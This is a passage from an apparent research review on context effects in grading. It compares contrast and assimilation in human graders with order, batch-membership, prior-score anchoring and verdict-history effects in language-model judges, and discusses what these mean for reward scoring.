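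Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different explanation, selective accessibility, in the late 1990s. When people consider whether the true value might equal the displayed number, they think of facts that suggest it does. Those facts are then easier to recall when they make their own estimate. In one of Mussweiler and Strack's experiments, people who had considered a high average price for cars were quicker to recognise words associated with expensive cars, which insufficient adjustment doesn't predict.

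The two explanations make different predictions about grading. Suppose a teacher sees a colleague's mark of 9 before reading an essay. If the teacher starts at 9 and adjusts too little, the mark will be too high, but the teacher may notice the same strengths and weaknesses as they would have without seeing the 9. Under selective accessibility, the teacher will also find more to praise. Both explanations predict that the displayed number pulls the mark toward it, whereas the items themselves can push a judgment in either direction.

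### Conditions for contrast and assimilation

The studies of sequential grading differ in several respects at once, which makes their results hard to reconcile.

| Graders | Earlier items | Effect on the next score |
|---|---|---|
| Grant and job interviewers | Mainly the previous candidate | Contrast |
| Physicians | Three scripted videos | Contrast |
| Examiners at Keele | Up to three live students | None found |
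| Chinese essay raters | Nine essays | Assimilation |
| Search assessors (Scholer and colleagues) | The first documents for a query | Contrast |
| Search assessors (Shokouhi and colleagues) | One relevant document | Assimilation |
| Search assessors (Shokouhi and colleagues) | One irrelevant document | Contrast |

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* suggests that people assimilate when items seem alike, as essays on the same topic do. In the interviews, however, similarity strengthened contrast. When the previous candidate was more like the current one in gender, field of study and family background than the candidate before that was, a favourable vote for the previous candidate lowered the current candidate's chance of one by about 8 percentage points. When the previous candidate was the less similar of the two, the drop was about 2 points.

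These results are compatible if similarity in kind and similarity in quality have different effects. Two candidates from the same field are easy to compare, and if one is much better, the comparison lowers the other's rating. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that large differences in quality accounted for most of the contrast. The search findings also fit, since the assessors showed contrast only after irrelevant documents, which differ most from relevant ones. The Chinese study doesn't report whether assimilation was weaker when an essay was much better or worse than those before it, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

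Shokouhi and colleagues suggest that seeing many good documents raises an assessor's general standard and so produces contrast, while seeing a single document only leads the assessor to expect that the next will be similar. This could explain the two search studies, but the interview and essay studies found the reverse. A single previous candidate produced strong contrast, and a run of high-scoring essays was associated with assimilation.

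Longer gaps weaken both effects. In the grant interviews, the drop after a favourable vote was about half as large when at least an hour had passed, and close to zero when the previous interview had taken place the day before. Attali found less assimilation when raters took longer between essays. Radbruch and Schiprowski also compared candidates whom the interviewer had seen equally long ago, between 45 and 90 minutes earlier, and found that an earlier candidate had more influence when no other interview had taken place since.

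**Items and scores.** In all these studies the graders both saw the earlier work and scored it, so either could have influenced their later scores. In the interview study, Radbruch and Schiprowski held the interviewer's previous vote constant and found that a stronger previous candidate, as rated by other evaluators, still lowered the next rating, so the interviewers were reacting to more than their own last decision. A cleaner test would show some graders only the earlier work and others only the earlier scores.

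More experienced Chinese raters showed less assimilation, as did those whose scores agreed better with other raters'. Among interviewers, the contrast effect was about as strong in experienced ones, who had attended several earlier workshops, as in those who had attended none, and training made no difference. In early 2023 the grant programme told interviewers about contrast and how to counteract it, but the effect did not change detectably, and the estimates rule out a reduction by half or more. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* reports that examiners also lack insight into their own susceptibility.

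Lack of training therefore can't explain why some studies find contrast. Workload is a more plausible explanation. The Chinese raters scored more than 330 essays a day on average, while grant interviewers held six interviews of about 35 minutes. Attali argues that professional raters work almost automatically, which leaves little room for deliberate comparison. None of these studies tested whether changing the workload changes the direction of the effect.

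### Perception, use of the scale and quotas

When a borderline performance gets a lower grade after a good one, the grader may have seen it as worse, or may have seen it the same way and used the scale differently. The grade alone doesn't show which happened. Mellers and Birnbaum's experiment with exam scores suggested that judges used the scale differently, but those judges had only two numbers to consider. A consultation with a patient has many more features that a grader might notice or overlook.

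In *Comparatively salient*, Gingerich, Schokking and Yeates therefore examined what graders wrote. They used an earlier experiment in which 61 clinicians scored good, borderline and poor videos in different orders and wrote feedback for the trainees. Forty-five people, most of them health professionals or students, sorted the feedback by content without knowing the order of the videos. When the good video followed a poor one, more of the comments on it were entirely complimentary. Clinicians who saw the borderline video first often praised the trainee's thorough questions about the patient's history, but only one clinician who saw it after the good video did so. For the poor video, neither the scores nor the content of the comments changed significantly with the order.

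This suggests that an earlier performance can change which features a grader notices. But clinicians may also have chosen comments to justify a score they had already settled on. The difference matters for ranking because items in the same context keep their order in range-frequency theory, while a change in what graders notice could reverse that order.

An informal quota could also produce an effect that resembles contrast. Neither the grant programme nor the company limited the number of favourable votes per day, but interviewers may still have had a number in mind. Interviewers also gave earlier candidates lower ratings when strong candidates came later, which suggests that they revised their scores after seeing everyone. They may have done so to meet a target, or because they had learned what standard to expect. Simonsohn and Gino found in 2013 that business school interviewers were less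 likely to recommend an applicant the more applicants they had already recommended that day, and attributed this to a daily target of this kind.

The extra influence of the previous candidate is harder to explain by a simple target for the day, because such a target would make the number of favourable votes matter, not their order. Interviewers might instead have committed the gambler's fallacy, believing that another strong candidate was unlikely after a strong one. Two favourable votes in a row should then have reduced the next candidate's chances more than one did, but Radbruch and Schiprowski found no sign of that. At the company, a candidate's score for cognitive skills also depended more on the previous person's cognitive skills than on that person's leadership and teamwork. The results for leadership and teamwork scores were too uncertain to confirm the same pattern. Contrast is the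 simplest explanation for these findings, although interviewers with separate expectations for each skill could produce some of them.

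## Experiments with several responses in one prompt

In joint scoring, a language model usually writes its scores one after another, so its context for each later score includes the other items and the scores it has already given. Researchers first tested for such context effects on search results, where language models had begun to replace human relevance assessors.

### Threshold priming

Threshold priming is a contrast effect in which the first documents a human assessor reads can shift the scores they give to later ones. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* tests for it in language models, using ten search queries and passages that people had already rated from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact answer). Each prompt opened with four or eight passages, all rated 3 or all rated 0, followed by four or eight target passages rated 2. The targets were the same after both openings, which made their scores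 directly comparable. There were 20 trials per query for each of three combinations: four opening passages and four targets, four and eight, and eight and eight.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa2-13B all showed contrast at all three prompt lengths. In the shortest prompts, GPT-4 gave the targets an average of 1.08 after excellent passages and 1.67 after irrelevant ones. (The paper calls this model GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4o in others.) For a query about the life cycle of fleas, the averages were 0.88 and 1.74. But for a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4 scored the targets slightly higher after excellent passages at two of the three lengths.

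LLaMa2-70B showed contrast only in the shortest prompts. With four opening passages and eight targets, the difference was not significant (p = 0.434), and with eight of each, the direction reversed (p = 0.049). The reversal was tiny, as targets averaged 1.75 after excellent passages and 1.70 after irrelevant ones. Results also varied widely between queries, with five showing significant assimilation and two showing significant contrast.

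Range-frequency theory predicts much more contrast than this experiment found. With w = 0.5 and no residual context, targets at the bottom of a group of eight would score about 0.3, and targets at the top about 2.7. The gap between GPT-4's scores was a quarter of that size. The prompt described each score in words, which may have given the model a standard that the passages could only partly displace. The result also fits the rival theories, because replacing irrelevant passages with excellent ones changes the mean, the end points and the targets' rank together.

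Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether assigning a personality to the model would reduce the gap between the two contexts. They instructed GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA 3 models to judge as a person with a certain personality would, for example one who is emotionally stable or very open to new experiences. They tried ten personalities in eight setups, which differed in batch length and in whether the targets had a rating of 1 or 2. Emotional stability reduced the gap in six of the eight setups for every model. High agreeableness reduced it in all eight for both LLaMA models and in none for GPT-3.5.

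Across all personalities and models, the gap shrank in 136 of 240 comparisons, only slightly more than the half expected if the prompts changed the gap at random. Chen and colleagues did not report the size of the improvements or check whether the scores remained accurate. A prompt could reduce the gap by making a model give every passage a similar score.

### Separability and random batches

The priming experiments used extreme contexts. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, studied a more ordinary situation, in which someone puts many unrelated items into one prompt to save money. That person assumes that the grader is separable, meaning that the score of an item does not depend on its context:

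$$Y_i(c) = Y_i(c') \quad \text{for every item } i \text{ and all contexts } c \text{ and } c'$$

Y is the score that item i receives. The context c consists of the item's position in the list, the membership (which other items share the prompt), and the order of those other items. Pointwise scoring is separable by design, apart from random variation between calls, but joint scoring is not guaranteed to be.

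In one example, Xie and Alanwar use a school science question about how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance. The reference answer places the optimum within the range, and a student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The model Qwen3-4B marked this answer correct when grading it alone, but marked it partly correct in two random batches of 25 and correct in a third.

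The full experiment covered three tasks with 2,000 items each. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated how harmful social media comments were, graded short science answers, and predicted the star ratings of reviews. Each model scored every item alone and in three independent random partitions of the 2,000 items into batches of 25. Xie and Alanwar converted each score into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an answer was correct, and measured the share of decisions that changed from one partition to another, which they call the flip rate.

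Language models also react to trivial changes in a prompt, so a flip rate needs a baseline. For baselines, Xie and Alanwar renamed the items' labels (from c0 to m0, for example) and reworded the instruction. They also ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel to measure numerical noise in the hardware.

On harm and short-answer grading, a new random partition changed 11 to 22 percent of decisions. The most disruptive baseline changed 4.2 to 8.4 percent, at least 6.5 percentage points fewer for every model. The grading prompt included an explicit statement that each answer is graded on its own, so such an instruction does not make a grader separable.

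Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters were more stable. A new partition changed 5.9 to 14.6 percent of their decisions, 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more than the largest baseline. This gap was smaller for the larger Gemma and GLM models than for the smaller ones, but within the Qwen3 family it shrank with size only on grading.

Star ratings were much less affected. A new partition changed only 2.9 to 3.9 percent of decisions about whether a review had at least four stars, 1.4 to 2.0 points above the baselines. The predicted rating changed for 16 to 21 percent of reviews, but usually without crossing that cutoff. Xie and Alanwar required in advance that the lower confidence limit of the gap from baseline be at least two points. All five models met this criterion on grading and none did on star ratings, so Xie and Alanwar limit their claim to tasks with real ambiguity.

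A grader's confidence only partly predicts which decisions will change when it scores several items in one prompt. On the harm and grading tasks, 14 to 38 percent of decisions changed when the model's confidence on the item alone had been low, and 6 to 21 percent changed when it had been high. Using smaller batches only partly reduces these changes. With five items per prompt, 9 to 16 percent of decisions differed from those the model made about single items, compared with 12 to 23 percent with fifty.

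### Order, slot and neighbours

A new partition changes an item's slot, its neighbours and their order all at once. To separate these factors, Xie and Alanwar built more batches that changed only some of them. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B on the harm task.

| What changes for the item | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 9.3% |
| Order and slot | 12.8% |
| Order and neighbours | 13.0% |
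| Order, slot and neighbours | 14.9% |

Reshuffling a batch changes everything except the neighbours, so new neighbours add 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points to the flip rate, or 14 percent of the flips. Similarly, a new slot adds 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points.

The subtraction works because of a general property of variance. Let f(c) be 1 if the decision in context c is yes and 0 if it is no, and let c′ be the same context with some of its parts redrawn at random. Then

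$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f(c)-f(c'))^2\right]$$

is the average variance that the redrawn parts cause, and for a yes-or-no decision it equals half the flip rate. The difference between G for a completely new context and G for a reshuffled batch is the variance due to membership alone.

The estimate of order's contribution needs correcting because Xie and Alanwar measured it at only five slots, including the first, where 4.0 percent of decisions changed, compared with 9.9 to 11.8 percent at the other four. When they weighted the slots to represent a whole batch, order accounted for 69 percent of Qwen3-8B's flips on harm. Across the five models on harm and grading, order accounted for 62 to 80 percent of flips and membership for 0 to 14 percent.

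Membership is therefore sometimes the smallest part of the effect, and the evidence for it depends on the method. The measure that Xie and Alanwar chose before the experiment gave the first slot too much weight and overstated the influence of the neighbours. With better weights, membership narrowly passes or narrowly fails their criterion, depending on how they estimate the order effect. A later experiment provides stronger evidence. Each model graded every batch in nine orders, and the membership effect was clearly above zero for all five models on both tasks.

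If the program shuffles the responses, an order effect mostly adds noise to the reward, but a membership effect can change systematically as the policy improves, because each response is then graded alongside better ones.

### Small score changes, many changed decisions

The order of the responses in a prompt, and which other responses are included, can change a grader's decision even when they change the score only slightly. Suppose the grader has a hidden continuous score for each item and outputs yes when that score exceeds a cutoff. A small disturbance to the scores flips only the decisions on items close to the cutoff. Doubling the size of the disturbance roughly doubles the number of flips but quadruples the variance, so the flip rate grows with the square root of the variance.

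Xie and Alanwar derive this relation for normally distributed scores. If context contributes a small share D of the total variance and the cutoff lies h standard deviations from the mean, the flip rate is approximately

$$F \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}\,e^{-h^2/2}$$

With the cutoff at the mean, a context that contributes 1 percent of the variance flips 4.5 percent of decisions, and one that contributes 10 percent flips about 14 percent. These rates apply directly to a pass-or-fail reward, but with a finely graded reward, many of the same shifts would be small changes in score.

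Accuracy hides the effect because two sets of decisions can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual items. Let e_A and e_B be the error rates of the two sets, and e_AB the share of items that both get wrong. The flip rate between them is

$$F = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$$

If each set has 30 errors in 100 items, the number of differing decisions can range from 0, when the errors are the same, to 60, when the sets have no errors in common.

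Xie and Alanwar's main measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010 on the harm and grading tasks. Most developers would probably accept a loss of that size without suspecting that up to a fifth of individual decisions depended on the batch. AUROC also doesn't detect a general shift in severity. Gemma-4 classified 49 percent of comments as harmful when given them one at a time and 31 percent in batches, but its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

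### Voting over permutations and batches

A common remedy for order effects is to grade the same batch in several random orders and take the majority decision for each item. Xie and Alanwar tested this with two partitions and measured how often their majority decisions still differed. Three orders left 71 to 76 percent of the original flips, five left 60 to 69 percent, and nine, which require nine times as much grading as one, left 52 to 60 percent.

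Some of the remaining flips are due to batch membership, because an item keeps the same neighbours in every order. Majority voting also removes noise slowly, because it ignores how close each score was to the cutoff. Xie and Alanwar's statistical model predicts that voting over nine orders would leave 42 to 45 percent of flips even if membership had no effect. With unlimited orders, it predicts that two batches would still disagree on 4.5 to 8.9 percent of items.

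Voting over different batches also varies which items are graded together. Each model graded every item in fifteen independent batches. The majority decision differed from the decision made when the item was graded alone in 8.4 to 17.8 percent of cases, compared with 10.9 to 19.8 percent for a single batch. Batching therefore shifts decisions as well as making them noisier. Much of that shift is specific to individual items, since about four fifths of the disagreement remained after Xie and Alanwar adjusted the cutoff so that batches produced as many positive decisions as single-item grading.

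These results do not show that the single-item decision is correct. When it differed from the majority decision across fifteen batches, the majority decision matched the human label more often than the single-item decision did in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Other answers can help a grader, for example by showing it what a complete answer contains.

### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

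Other items could influence a score through their texts or through the verdicts the model has already written about them. Xie and Alanwar call these the text channel and the verdict channel. To separate the two, they stopped the model just before it wrote a target item's score, edited what it had read or written, and checked which score it would then give. They did this for 200 targets per task, placing each in the middle of a batch and then at the end.

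| Edit before the target's score | Decisions changed on harm and grading |
|---|---|
| Neighbours' texts from another batch | 9–26% |
| Earlier verdicts from another batch | 7–23% |
| Both from another batch | 9–22% |
| Earlier verdicts shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by single-item verdicts | 2–12% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Neighbours' texts replaced by dashes | 12–41% |

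Both channels clearly matter, and so does the content of the verdicts. Lowering every verdict by one level often changed far more decisions than replacing the verdicts with the ones the model gave when it graded each neighbour alone.

Replacing both texts and verdicts always changed fewer decisions than the sum of the two separate edits, and in seven of the ten combinations of model and task it changed fewer than either edit alone, so the total effect can't be divided into a separate share for each channel. One explanation is that a prompt is confusing when its verdicts don't match its texts. In many of the cases where the channels interacted most strongly, the mismatched versions left the model less certain about the target. The separate edits show that each channel can change a decision, but they probably exaggerate its effect in a natural batch.

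These figures also don't show the direction of the effect. Lower earlier verdicts could pull the target's verdict down or make the target look better by comparison, and the number of changed decisions would be the same.

### From random batches to response groups

Random batches test whether a grader is separable, but they test range-frequency theory poorly because their range and skew hardly vary. If 40 percent of the answers in a large collection are correct, a random batch of 25 contains about ten correct ones, give or take two or three. Nearly every batch includes both clearly good and clearly bad answers, so an item's position between the best and the worst changes little. A random group of four from the same collection would contain no correct answer 13 percent of the time. Which answers are grouped together could therefore matter much more in small groups than it did in Xie and Alanwar's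 batches.

The items in those batches also answered different questions or came from unrelated conversations. The responses in a GRPO group all answer the same prompt, which makes them easier to compare. Human interviewers showed stronger contrast effects when successive candidates had similar backgrounds, so experiments with unrelated items may understate the effect in GRPO groups.

In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model judge a relevant document for each query 30 times, alongside one or nine other candidates for the same query. In one condition the batch stayed identical, in another only the order changed, and in a third both the order and the other documents changed. The increase in variance from one condition to the next gives a rough estimate of each factor's share. With two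 documents, order accounted for 16 percent of the variance and the choice of the other document for about 9 percent. With ten documents, order accounted for 36 percent and the choice of the other documents still for about 9 percent. The rest was ordinary randomness in the model's output.

Huang and colleagues also explain how a neighbour can supply useful information. Suppose a query is about the ecological role of sea otters in kelp forests. A passage about sea urchins destroying kelp looks irrelevant by itself but becomes relevant beside a passage explaining that otters eat urchins. The score should then change with the context, and neither contrast nor assimilation describes this change well.

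*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to scoring a response group. In one of its three tasks, a model scored several responses to the same prompt together, in each of ten random orders. With Qwen3-4B, whether the top-scoring response was a right choice depended on the order for 65.4 percent of prompts. Frohmann and colleagues also recorded which pair of responses the scores would select as a preferred and a rejected example for training another model. That pair differed between two random orders 87.7 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for a scorer that ranked four responses at random.

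In this experiment, the program put the same placeholder in every score position instead of having the model write scores, and recorded the model's probability for each possible score there. Order can therefore have a large effect even when the model can't see its own earlier scores.

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, changed the pair 48.9 percent of the time when the program broke ties without regard to the order of presentation. Nearly half of the candidate pairs it scored were ties, so the figure depends on the tie-breaking rule. It rose to 85.1 percent when the program left tied responses in the order they appeared, but many of the changes then came from the sorting rule rather than the scores.

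Frohmann and colleagues reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of changes from 87.7 to 63.6 percent by averaging its scores over ten orders of the responses. They also trained the model to give each response the same score in different orders, which gave a rate of 66.1 percent with a single order. Joint scoring improved the choice of response most on sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, but made it worse on another set. Removing the influence of other responses could therefore also remove useful comparisons.

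Frohmann and colleagues varied the order of the responses in their test but not their quality. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) offers the nearest hint about skew. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida had two models decide which studies to include in five literature reviews, first one study at a time and then in random batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6 to 26.7 percent of decisions for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3 to 14.0 percent for GPT-5-mini. The table shows the net change in the share of studies each model included, in percentage points.

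| Studies that belonged in the review | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

When Llama read studies in batches instead of one at a time, it included more studies in the four reviews where few belonged and far fewer in the balanced one. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may move toward an intermediate proportion of inclusions within each batch. This resembles the frequency principle, under which a judge with two categories would put half the items in each. The principle can explain the drop in the balanced review only if Llama had included well over half of those studies when it read them one at a time.

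Telling Llama the true proportion did not counteract this tendency. In batches, that sentence changed none of its 6,642 decisions.

The pattern is weak evidence for an effect of skew, because only one review was balanced and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent rise in the other four. The reviews also differed in their subjects and inclusion criteria, and a batch prompt differs from a single-study prompt in other ways besides including neighbouring studies. A direct test would keep the criteria and the target studies fixed and change only the share of good studies around them.

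## Experiments with earlier verdicts and displayed scores

A grader can also see earlier grading in a displayed prior score, a long chat or a scored example. Experiments have found that judgments shift in all three cases, though the direction is harder to establish than some published summaries suggest.

### A rejected earlier attempt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied programs that have a draft revised until it passes and show the grader its last score. Eight graders scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with five texts each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be competent but not exceptional. Each grader scored each text under three conditions:

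- **No metadata:** the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric.
- **Revision notice:** the prompt also described the text as a revision.
- **Prior score:** the prompt described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number and displayed a prior score between 0 and 3.99.

A score of 4 counted as acceptance, so every prior score implied that an earlier attempt had failed. The program drew these scores at random, but the prompt presented them as genuine. The experiment made 100 calls for each combination of grader, text, condition and output randomness, which had four settings. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score.

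The table compares the prior-score condition with no metadata.

| Grader | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

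For every grader except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero. Claude's interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, because the effect varied greatly between texts. The acceptance rates of the last two Llama models did not change detectably.

DeepSeek-R1's average score fell almost four times as far as Gemma's, but its acceptance rate fell less, probably because fewer of its scores were near the cutoff.

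The average score for code review fell by only 0.05, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers. Graders' ability to check the work does not seem to explain the difference, because factual answers can also be checked and their scores fell most. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only five texts per category, so the difference may depend on the particular texts.

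Of the 60 grader-text pairs that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 without metadata, 50 shifted downward, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. Limited room to rise therefore can't fully explain the downward shift, though it could make random disturbances look like one when a text already scores close to 5.

### How much the number itself matters

The lower scores are compatible with anchoring like that in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, but the design doesn't isolate the effect of the number. The prior-score prompt also adds an attempt number and arranges the metadata differently from the revision notice. And because every prior score was a failing one, a grader that was more critical of previously rejected work would produce much the same result. Prior scores of 4.5 or 5 would have helped separate the two explanations, since under anchoring a high number should raise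 the score of a mediocre text.

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at one piece of creative writing, using GPT-4.1 and prior scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9. The piece averaged 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 assigned a 93 percent probability to 5 as the first digit of the score. With a prior score, that probability dropped to almost zero and nearly all of it moved to 4, whichever of the four prior scores the prompt displayed. The presence of the metadata therefore seemed to matter much more than the value of the prior score.

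Llama-3.2-3B showed this pattern more weakly. Two larger Llama models barely reacted to the metadata, so their lack of response to different values is uninformative.

The digit 4 covers every score from 4.0 to 4.9, so this measurement could miss smaller movements. In a second test of GPT-4.1, on a summary about relativity, the value of the prior score did matter. The average score was 4.25 without metadata and 3.82 with a prior score. When a prior score was shown, the new score rose by 0.27 for each additional point in it. On the fitted line, a prior score of 1 gives about 3.4, and a prior score of 3.9 gives about 4.2, nearly the same as no metadata. For this text, the result looks much more like anchoring.

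Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, used a better control. They tested three models that return scores and probabilities directly instead of writing an answer. Each model scored 1,500 texts per task. One version of the prompt included a rating near the top of the scale, attributed to a previous automated evaluator, and another included a rating near the bottom. The prompts were otherwise identical, so the presence of metadata can't explain a difference in the results. The table gives that difference as a percentage of the full scale.

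| Task | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour of edited headlines | 2.5 | 2.1 | 19.1 |
| Helpfulness of responses | 11.8 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| Relevance of summaries | 5.2 | 0.8 | 10.3 |

Scores moved toward the reported verdict in all nine cases. The largest difference would be about 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The shift is assimilation, but not anchoring on a number, because the prompt described the earlier rating in words. It is still unknown whether graders that write out their answers respond the same way.

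Perplexity Decider gave identical scores when Agrawal and Mamidi repeated a prompt unchanged, yet it was the most influenced model on two of the three tasks. A developer who checks a grader only by running the same prompt several times would miss this influence.

Displayed labels can also shift judgments toward them. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 219 samples from a messaging company's compliance system into three categories. When the prompt displayed a randomly chosen wrong category as the earlier result, accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent, and agreement with the displayed category rose from 11.4 to 18.7 percent. Nearly all the additional errors therefore matched the displayed category, which is difficult to explain by general confusion or severity.

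Displayed labels also made old mistakes harder to correct. An earlier classifier had mislabelled another 222 samples. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of them without metadata and 23.0 percent with a revision notice, but only 11.3 percent when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues changed the prompt to try to keep earlier scores from influencing GPT-4.1 when it graded the relativity summary. One version of the prompt said that prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata must not influence the judgment. Another asked for a separate analysis of each criterion before the score.

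| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with a prior score | Change | Rise per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither instruction reduced the total drop. The warning stopped the new score from following the prior score, so it may have removed the anchoring but left a reaction to the rest of the metadata. Step-by-step analysis made the new score follow the prior score more closely. Perhaps writing the analysis gave GPT-4.1 more opportunity to take the prior score into account, but the experiment didn't test that. It also covered only one grader and one text.

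The warning worked better on the compliance samples. Accuracy was 74.4 percent both with and without the wrong label, although the confidence interval for the change extends about five percentage points in either direction. GPT-4.1 switched to the displayed wrong label on 4.3 percent of the samples it had classified correctly without metadata, compared with 10.2 percent under the standard prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy still fell by 5.5 points, which was not clearly different from the 7.8-point drop under the standard prompt.

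Agrawal and Mamidi included a similar instruction whenever their models chose between two texts. They told the models to judge only the text and described the feedback from earlier readers as separate metadata. The prompt then claimed that 80 percent of readers had preferred one text and 20 percent the other. Swapping the two percentages changed Perplexity Decider's choice in 40.4 percent of the humour pairs. The instruction didn't prevent the effect. It may have reduced it, but they didn't test a version without the instruction for comparison.

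### Long histories of yes and no

*AMEL* (accumulated message effects on LLM judgments), an experiment chutapp published on GitHub, tested whether a history of verdicts on other items changes how a model judges the current one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items: whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments. In some histories 90 percent of the verdicts were "yes", in others 90 percent were "no", and the rest were balanced. The earlier verdicts were correct, so a mostly negative history contained mostly bad items.

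The experiment produced 84,088 responses. In 15.3 percent of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common answer differed from the one the model gave without a history. Histories had a larger effect on items where the model was already inconsistent (a standardized effect of 0.36) than on items where it always gave the same answer (0.15). Mostly negative histories changed the share of answers by an average of 16.9 percentage points, ignoring direction, compared with 11.1 points for mostly positive ones.

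The direction is less clear, because the definition of the bias score conflicts with the published interpretation. For a history dominated by one verdict, the score is

$$B = P(\text{dominant verdict} \mid \text{history}) - P(\text{dominant verdict} \mid \text{no history})$$

The value is positive when the model moved toward the history and negative when it moved away. It averaged −0.113 after mostly negative histories, +0.053 after mostly positive ones and −0.054 over all histories, including balanced ones. chutapp interprets the negative overall value as a shift toward "no" and summarizes the result as assimilation. But by the definition, −0.113 means that "no" became less common after mostly negative histories, so the share of "yes" answers rose by 11 points after those histories and by 5 after mostly positive ones.

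Other results from the experiment support the definition. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a customer's angry demand for a refund all ten times when it judged the comment alone, and accepted it all ten times after a mostly negative history, which gives a bias score of −1. On the code questions without a history, the average probability of "yes" was about 13 percent for GPT-4.1 Nano and 14 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, and it rose after both kinds of history. In a follow-up with these two models, mostly negative histories gave bias scores between −0.32 and −0.39. The share of "yes" answers could not have fallen that far from such a low starting point.

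If the definition is right, models became more likely to answer "yes" after any series of evaluations, especially after a negative one. The difference between negative and positive histories is a contrast effect. It was strongest for ambiguous items, where the share of "yes" answers rose by about 21 points after negative histories and by about 4 after positive ones.

A later analysis of the same data reports assimilation when the history matches an item's correct answer and contrast when it doesn't. However, answers on clearly bad items barely changed, and the analysis counts "yes" as the correct answer for all other items, including the ambiguous ones. The reported assimilation and contrast are therefore mostly the same rise in "yes" answers. Chutapp has published the individual responses with the type of history that preceded each one, so counting the "yes" answers after each type would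 show the direction of the effect without using the bias score.

**Length and placement.** The average bias score was about the same after 5 judgments as after 50. In the follow-up, the shift was the same whether five negative judgments came at the beginning of a 50-turn conversation, came at the end, or were spread throughout it. Those five may have added very little, because the other 45 judgments were balanced, and balanced histories alone had already produced shifts of similar size on the same code questions (−0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama). The result therefore may not show that a few biased verdicts are enough wherever they appear.

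When the history consisted of 50 trivia questions and answers, the shifts were much smaller, at −0.05 and −0.18. The models apparently reacted mainly to the presence of earlier evaluations, which would also explain why adding more evaluations made little difference. Every history contained at least five judgments, so the experiment can't show how quickly the effect appears. This matters for GRPO because a grader that scores a group of four or eight responses in one chat would score many of them after fewer than five verdicts.

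Code questions were the most affected in this experiment, whereas code review was the least affected by a prior score. The kind of task therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a grader will shift. The exact question may matter more, since "ready for production" leaves a lot of room for judgment.

### Scores attached to reference answers

Many grading prompts include a reference answer, and some also give its score. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) became interested in how this affects grading after they added an example of a 4-point response to a grader for a financial assistant and the scores of unrelated responses changed (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*).

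The study tested five graders on two benchmarks with 4,781 responses in total, using a scale from 1 to 5. The benchmarks already contained reference answers worth 5 points. For the lower scores, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing answers to match each score's description and checking each other's answers.

When the prompt included a reference worth between 1 and 4 points, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give responses a score similar to the reference's. A 5-point reference pulled scores toward its own less strongly. It still changed between 35 and 49 percent of all scores compared with using no reference, but the resulting scores agreed best with human ratings, so a change in score is not necessarily an error.

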